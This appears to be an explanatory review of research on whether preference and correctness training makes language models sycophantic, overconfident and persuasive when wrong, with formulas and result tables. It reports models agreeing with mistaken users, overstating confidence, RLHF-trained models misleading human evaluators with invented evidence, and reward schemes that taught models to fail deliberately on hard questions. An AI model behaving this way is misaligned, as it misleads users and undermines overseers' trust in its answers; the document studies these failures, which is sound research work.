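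Suppose that half of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user, that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and that $\beta$ is 0.25. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so their $\beta$ would be 4.) The last factor is then $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds of agreement rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to about 88%. A score gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

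The effect is small if the model knows the answer well. By the same calculation, a model that agrees with the mistaken user only 1% of the time before training would do so about 7% of the time afterwards. If corrections scored 0.5 higher than agreeing answers instead, agreement would fall from 50% to 12%. Real scores also vary within each type of answer, so under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise agreement even if corrections score better on average.

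Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

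This supports the mechanism, but corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the mechanism alone does not show that preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall. A checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning did agree with mistaken users more often than its SFT predecessor. Sharma and colleagues had found that some kinds of sycophancy rose in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, but that using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds. They also found that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

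Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake and so think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, whose voters rate replies to their own messages, fits this prediction, though the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

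### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before it than after it. Companies rarely release the checkpoints needed to test this, but a few open projects do. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face at every training stage. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

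They used three benchmarks. SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and, when the model answers correctly, argues for a wrong answer in increasingly forceful ways. A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues has users describe themselves and their beliefs and then ask the model to take a side, so that a model with no lean would score 50%. ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and measures whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing of the problem. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

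| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
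| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The biggest changes on ELEPHANT came from SFT. For example, the OLMo 3 base model validated the user's feelings in 47% of its coherent answers to advice questions, and after SFT the model did so in 84% of its answers. People who answered the same questions did so 19% of the time.

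These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are fairly honest until training on raters' preferences makes them less so. Still, the 92% figure understates the contribution of preference training on the opinion questions, where a neutral score is 50% rather than zero. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its eventual lean after SFT, and preference training added the rest.

Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Part of ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to posts whose authors the forum judged to be at fault. After DPO, OLMo 3 validated these authors' feelings in 88% of its replies, up from 74%, but accepted their framing in 71%, down from 88%. The largest late increase in the table was OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions. It came after preference training, in a stage of reinforcement learning meant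 to reward answers that a program can check, so raters' liking for agreement does not easily explain it.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers, and took the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. Pushing the activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then ran training examples through each model and measured how far the resulting activity lay along the direction. SFT and preference data had broadly similar averages, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from SFT.

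That comparison probably underestimates the effect of preference training, which depends on the difference between chosen and rejected answers. A small, consistent difference can matter even if the average example is no more sycophantic than the SFT data. In all three families, the chosen answers lay further along the direction than the rejected ones.

### What comes from predicting text

Models also start to represent sycophancy long before anyone rates their outputs. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that activation directions for traits such as sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished assistant. A model may represent a trait without displaying it, since predicting a flatterer's next line requires recognising flattery. But later training could strengthen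 the existing pattern.

Studies of how base models behave have disagreed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers had been measuring different behaviours under one name. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lines of models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They recorded how far the sentence moved the model towards B, which they call the *push*, as well as whether the answer changed. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's original answer, $x$ the suggested one and $s$ the added sentence, then

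$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(\hat{a})}{p(x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat{a} \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

The first term is the lead that the model's own answer had before the suggestion. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1.5. A model that gives its own answer 50% and the suggested one 25% has a lead of 0.7, so it switches. A model that gives them 90% and 5% has a lead of 2.9, so it doesn't switch, even though the suggestion moves it just as far. Post-training (SFT and everything after it) made the leads two to twenty times as large. A finished assistant can therefore change fewer answers than its base model without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

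Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also ranked the sources of those claims much as their released versions did. For instance, they shifted their answers more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. A base model and its released version went in the same direction in 196 of 200 such comparisons. Some of this deference hardly counts as agreement, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

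The tendency to give way after an objection developed differently. When a user expressed doubt without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model. Approval by raters does not seem to have introduced this behaviour, since it was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, it increased at each stage.

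In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about claims in the prompt. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a false earlier answer, and counted how often a cue changed a correct answer into the wrong one it pointed to. In four of five model families, the base model did this less than 4% as often as its finished version. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that initially answered fewer questions correctly had fewer answers that a cue could change. The prompts also differed from those Yao and colleagues used. Neither point clearly explains so large a difference, especially since the studies share several models. Because Gupta and colleagues compared only base and finished models, their result cannot separate the effect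 of SFT from that of preference training.

### Agreement that no rater approved

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that preference training had a large effect on OLMo 3, one of the models for which Yang and colleagues had found a small effect. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model dropped it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

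The preference data contained no obvious source of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which a model gave way to a mistaken objection. A model used as a judge classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only about 11% of the time. Under the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, a reward model trained on these pairs would have learned to favour correction.

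The cause lay in how the developers had made the data. For about half of the pairs, nobody compared the two answers. The developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer would be better. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that these two models give to an answer, the score that best explains the labels is

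$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

DPO therefore favours whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one. The large model also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. The trained model apparently picked up this tendency along with the large model's better qualities, even though the training text had nothing to do with objections.

Two experiments support this explanation. Training on the original labels for these pairs produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered it to 0.6%. The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers had less than half the effect of DPO, so the contrast with the rejected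 answers mattered. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible made no difference, which suggests the signal was spread thinly through the whole dataset.

The OLMo 3 results from Blank and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues may both be right. Most of the objections in Blank and colleagues' test gave no evidence, and none named another answer. SycEval's rebuttals argue for a particular wrong answer, and some invent an academic paper to support it. After SFT, OLMo 3 already gave way to these rebuttals about 60% of the time, so DPO had less room to raise that rate. Blank and colleagues also found that all their models gave way more often when the objection named an alternative.

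The studies agree that Tülu 3 gave in to users slightly less often after DPO. For that training, its developers had a GPT model judge answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, Tülu 3 gave in more than twice as often as it had after SFT. So preference training can make the same model more or less likely to give in, depending on how it is done.

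### Changing what the users want

DPO usually works from a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. In online reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own answers, so training can reinforce agreement when it earns a higher reward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comfort users played by another model, and based the reward on the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users and kept the rest of the training the same.

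The trained models then responded to 1,000 Reddit posts, half by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34–36%. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points, so it rose by roughly 15 to 22 points when half the users sought validation. The effect remained when the reward came from a judge that rated the whole conversation without being told what the user wanted, although the conversation included the user's reactions.

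The models had not become worse at telling the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two measures from signal-detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of blameless people whom the model clears of fault, $F$ is the share of people at fault whom it clears, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it clears people more readily. As the share of validation-seeking users rose, $c$ fell and $d'$ stayed the same or rose slightly. The model had no information about which users wanted validation, and it became more lenient with everyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share of people at fault whom the model cleared rose by nearly the same amount whether or not they asked it to tell them if they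 were wrong.

This is the clearest evidence that approval can cause agreement, because the researchers changed only whose approval the model was trained on. The main limits are that the users were simulated and most of the work used one small model. The experiment also casts some doubt on the benchmarks in the stage-by-stage comparison. The share of people wrongly cleared rose by 6 to 25 points, but ELEPHANT's measure of validation rose only slightly or fell, because it counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells users what they did wrong. Two of the four scores in Yang and colleagues' ELEPHANT average work this way, so the average could miss an increase in undeserved agreement.

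AI graders can introduce a similar pressure through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded answers that validated users' views or avoided correcting them. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rules that stressed the value and another with rules that stressed its opposite. Stressing the value led to more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, with an average rate of 39.9%, compared with 36.9% for the opposite. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

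### From small open models to commercial assistants

The stage-by-stage studies used small models that learned preferences mostly from fixed pairs. Commercial developers may use more reinforcement learning and feedback from real users, which would make Zhang and colleagues' experiment the closer comparison. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 on too much weight given to short-term preference signals. But researchers outside the companies, including Yang and colleagues, cannot test commercial models at each stage.

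Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from under 1% to 48%, with some Claude models near the low end. Preference training is standard for such assistants, so it evidently does not have to make a model highly sycophantic. But every model agreed more often when it received a short profile of the user before the message. The average increase was 7 percentage points, though it was only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

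SFT may not be free of approval's influence either. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data for their three models came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A small model could therefore pick up the commercial models' raters' preference for agreement before its own preference training begins. As a first check, the researchers scored human preference data from Reddit, and it lay lower on the sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data. This is consistent with AI-written answers being more sycophantic than human-written ones, but it does not show that preference training made them so.

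Approval may influence models even earlier, through their pretraining text. Qwen2.5 was the only base model in Gupta and colleagues' study that readily followed misleading cues. Its developers had used finished assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible explanation they could not test. Testing it would require training a model whose SFT examples and pretraining text contain nothing written or selected by a preference-trained model, and measuring sycophancy before and after preference training.

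Human writers could have a similar influence, since someone who writes example answers for an assistant is usually trying to be helpful and polite.

### How far agreement shows an approval-shaped bias

An assistant's agreement with a mistaken user isn't enough to show that training on approval caused it. The assistant may be following a pattern from ordinary text, where people often accept what an expert has just told them, or copying the manner of its SFT examples. Stronger evidence would be a change in which outputs earned approval in training, followed by a matching change in the model. Zhang and colleagues provide this for simulated users, and the grading rules provide weaker evidence of the same kind. It is reasonable to conclude that training on approval can make a model more inclined to agree, and sometimes does. There is much less support for the claim that it is the main source of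 sycophancy in today's assistants.

The OLMo 3 case only partly fits the idea of a bias shaped by approval. Labelling answers "chosen" made the model more likely to give way, but no grader had favoured giving way, and the chosen answers were not more agreeable. Approving one model's writing as a whole also passed on a habit that nobody had examined. Someone who checked whether the developers' graders favoured agreement would have found that they didn't and wrongly expected a less sycophantic model.

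The results of these experiments can all be explained without assuming that the model has beliefs about its graders. Zhang and colleagues' model became lenient with people who had asked for honesty. This is a poor way to please them, so it looks more like a general habit than a judgment about each user. In another version of the experiment, the training prompts included what each user wanted, and the model learned to clear nearly all of the users who wanted validation while being stricter with the rest. Reward-seeking would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of following the user preference given in the prompt.

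## Does it make them overclaim confidence and persuade people of wrong answers?

When a user asks a factual question without stating an opinion, the model has no view to agree with, but its answer can still win approval by sounding certain. People who can't check an answer may believe it because it is worded confidently or argued persuasively. If graders do this, training on their judgments could make models claim more certainty than their accuracy justifies and make their wrong answers harder to spot.

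### Measuring overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that is right only 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 40%.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three signs of a model's confidence: the probability it gives to the words of its answer, the figure it states when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can disagree. Users normally see only the text, so a model with well-calibrated probabilities can still mislead them.

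The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 90% for 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% for the other 40, of which 20 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

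The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better on both measures. They can disagree, as they do if the model in the example changes its claims but not its answers:

| Confidence claimed | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
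| 90% for the first 60 answers, 50% for the rest | 0.12 | 0.250 |
| 70% for the first 60 answers, 50% for the rest | 0 | 0.226 |
| 62% for every answer | 0 | 0.236 |

The last model gets a perfect ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so a user can't tell which answers to check. The Brier score penalises this. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model gives a confidence of $c$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is lowest when $c = p$.

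ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so researchers also compare average confidence with accuracy. Another measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

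Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They cite OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4, which did cover calibration, as evidence that RLHF can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. They attribute part of the problem to the chat format, because tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

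### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high confidence. They took pairs of answers from a public benchmark, one better than the other, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence score from 0 to 10. They picked high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

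When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had a low confidence figure and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the figures.

Preference data rarely contain confidence figures, so the reward models probably didn't learn this preference directly from raters. They may have learned to favour assertive wording and then extended this to numbers, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

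The trained policies also tended to express high confidence. Leng and colleagues compared two SFT models with versions trained further by DPO or by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the SFT models gave a wide range of confidence figures, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave figures near the top of the scale.

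Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy usually rose too, and a model whose stated confidence is always near 100% becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in 5 of the 6 tests where the model answered without reasoning first, but by less than 0.02 each time.

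The researchers tested this more directly by adding a request for a confidence figure to a quarter of the single-turn PPO prompts. Ordinary prompts did not include this request, so the reward model's preference for high figures had little chance to affect the policy. They trained one policy with the original reward model and another with a corrected one, which they had taught to prefer high figures on better answers and low figures on worse ones.

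They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + w(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

The reward model first scores the answer without its stated confidence, which gives $\hat{r}$. The running average of these scores is $\bar{r}$, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a weight, which the researchers set to 2. At a stated confidence of 90%, an answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8.

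For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, the results were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO with confidence requests, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with confidence requests, adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

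With the original reward model, asking the model for its confidence during training made its stated confidence less accurate and almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was higher than under ordinary PPO in five of the six datasets. Changing only how the training rewarded confidence cut this error by roughly half or more and barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

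This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence can make a policy overclaim. It also shows that training on approval doesn't have to cause overclaiming. The corrected reward model learned from judgments of which answer was better, without an answer key, and those judgments were enough to improve calibration once they affected the reward for sounding sure.

### Why guessing pays

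Models can also learn to overclaim from graders that score only correctness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that tests of accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would be better than abstaining even at a 1% chance. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining is better.

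The penalty can be set to make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Because a model can abstain when it is unsure, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that confident falsehoods are inevitable.

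Kalai and colleagues trace models' first errors to text prediction, before any grading, and say that accuracy-based evaluation then rewards guessing. Benchmarks affect models through developers, who may use the same scoring rule as a training reward or keep whichever version of a model scores best.

Guessing is different from overclaiming, because a model could guess and add that it has only a 30% chance of being right. A grader that checks only the answer would give the same score with or without this warning, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

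### How correctness rewards affect probabilities

Rewards for correctness can nevertheless make the probabilities inside a model too extreme. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which is right. A calibrated model would give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. It would be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it picked its answers with those probabilities, but 60% of the time if it always answered A. Training that maximises correctness therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

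Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning and DPO both sharpen probabilities in roughly this way, while SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data. To test this, they trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by each method on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages were:

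| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT was far better for calibration than reinforcement learning or DPO, but the results only partly support the abstract's claim that the other two methods "degraded confidence reliability". Both lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO reduced AUROC, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair poor calibration than of what caused it.

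The sharpening shows clearly in Xie and colleagues' CommonsenseQA results, which sort the answers into tenths by confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model's average confidence in the second-least-confident tenth was about 100%, but only 54% of those answers were right. After SFT, average confidence in the corresponding tenth was 61%, and 61% of the answers were right.

On trivia questions without supporting documents, the same reinforcement-trained model was sometimes far too underconfident. For one tenth of its answers, it estimated an average chance of about 1% of being right, but 44% of them were correct. Correctness rewards left the model with few mid-range confidence estimates, which is a different problem from constant overconfidence.

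This training did not use human approval. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and the DPO pairs ranked correct answers above wrong ones or, for mathematics and trivia, above an empty reply. The SFT examples were also correct answers suited to the tests, including accurate judgments of the model's own work. They were very different from the broad collections of example answers that developers use to teach an assistant its manner, so these figures don't show that ordinary SFT produces a calibrated assistant.

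### Paying for honest confidence

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared reward schemes in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families to answer questions and state their confidence. Each scheme sets one reward for a right answer and another for a wrong one, and both may depend on the stated confidence $c$.

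The simplest scheme pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A scheme based on the Brier score pays $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward under the second scheme is

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, and that reward rises with the chance. If the chance is 30%, its average reward is 0.09 if it says 30% and −0.27 if it says 90%. Under the simplest scheme, the average is 0.3 either way.

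Among the training schemes that gave no incentive to answer wrongly, correctness-only training generally produced the most overconfident models. The Brier-based scheme left Qwen 2.5 (3B) well calibrated on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, while reducing its accuracy almost not at all. On the easy problems, the model was right 95.3% of the time, against 95.4% under the correctness-only scheme. Other schemes reduced accuracy more. One that favours underconfidence lowered it from 53% to 33% on the easier part of a harder mathematics set.

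A badly designed reward for honesty can also teach a model to give wrong answers. If the reward depends only on calibration, a model can get the best possible score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Qwen's accuracy fell almost to zero under two such schemes, with replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Doubling the weight on calibration in the Brier-based scheme made this behaviour more selective. The best expected reward for a real attempt becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so deliberate failure earns more reward on hard questions. The researchers tested this on reading questions with some of the source documents removed. Compared with correctness-only training, Qwen's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The change followed the incentive closely, but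 a trained habit of giving up on difficult questions would also explain it.

### Approval and correctness as separate causes

Training on human approval and training on automatic tests can both leave a model overconfident, but in different ways. A reward model like those Leng and colleagues tested directly gives higher scores for sounding sure, even when the answer is bad. A reward based only on correctness does not depend on how sure the model sounds, so it leaves any overconfidence already in the model's wording uncorrected. It also encourages guessing and makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Both kinds of training can leave a bias that resembles approval-seeking, but only training on approval makes the model favour text that people find convincing.

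Commercial assistants normally go through both kinds of training, so a user who notices one being overconfident can't tell which caused it. The two causes also need separate remedies: correcting the reward model's bias toward assertive wording in ordinary chat, and penalising errors on tests that currently let the policy guess without penalty.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, found little sign that training a model to be sycophantic harms its calibration. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and added a smaller bonus for certain-sounding words. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). However, the training was short, and the model had resisted the wrong answers in two of three sample prompts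 beforehand. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer options, so the test could have missed a change in how certain the model's wording sounded.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Overconfidence matters more if it changes what people believe. The best-known test of whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, through special prompts or training data. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could do the same without anyone intending it.

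The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, it writes a Python program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

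The question-answering model was based on Llama-2-7B and the programming model on Deepseek-Coder-7B. After SFT, the researchers trained them with PPO on three reward signals:

- For one version of the question-answering model, the reward model had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments for the same task.
- For another version, the reward model had learned from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena voters.
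- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written about 2.4 simple tests each, so this was meant to imitate them.

The programming reward matched human judgment fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

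Human evaluators then judged the outputs from before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

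Correctness barely improved, but people approved the outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

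The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it missed. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the RLHF outputs, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase either. People also didn't try less hard, since programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

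Wen and colleagues also looked at why people were fooled. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the later inventions, which in one case included made-up economic statistics, more believable. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which exposed the error, but its later arguments stayed consistent. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark.

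To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the training had not rewarded convincing explanations. These results suggest that the original models became more persuasive because of what their training rewarded, not as a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

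### Problems in the training setup

Other researchers have since found serious problems with the reading experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, report that the code cut the stories off after 482 tokens during training, so the policy received only a small part of each one. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 88% of the shortened training stories lacked enough information to settle the question.

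The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When the critics ran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some and B for others. The SFT model supplied with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

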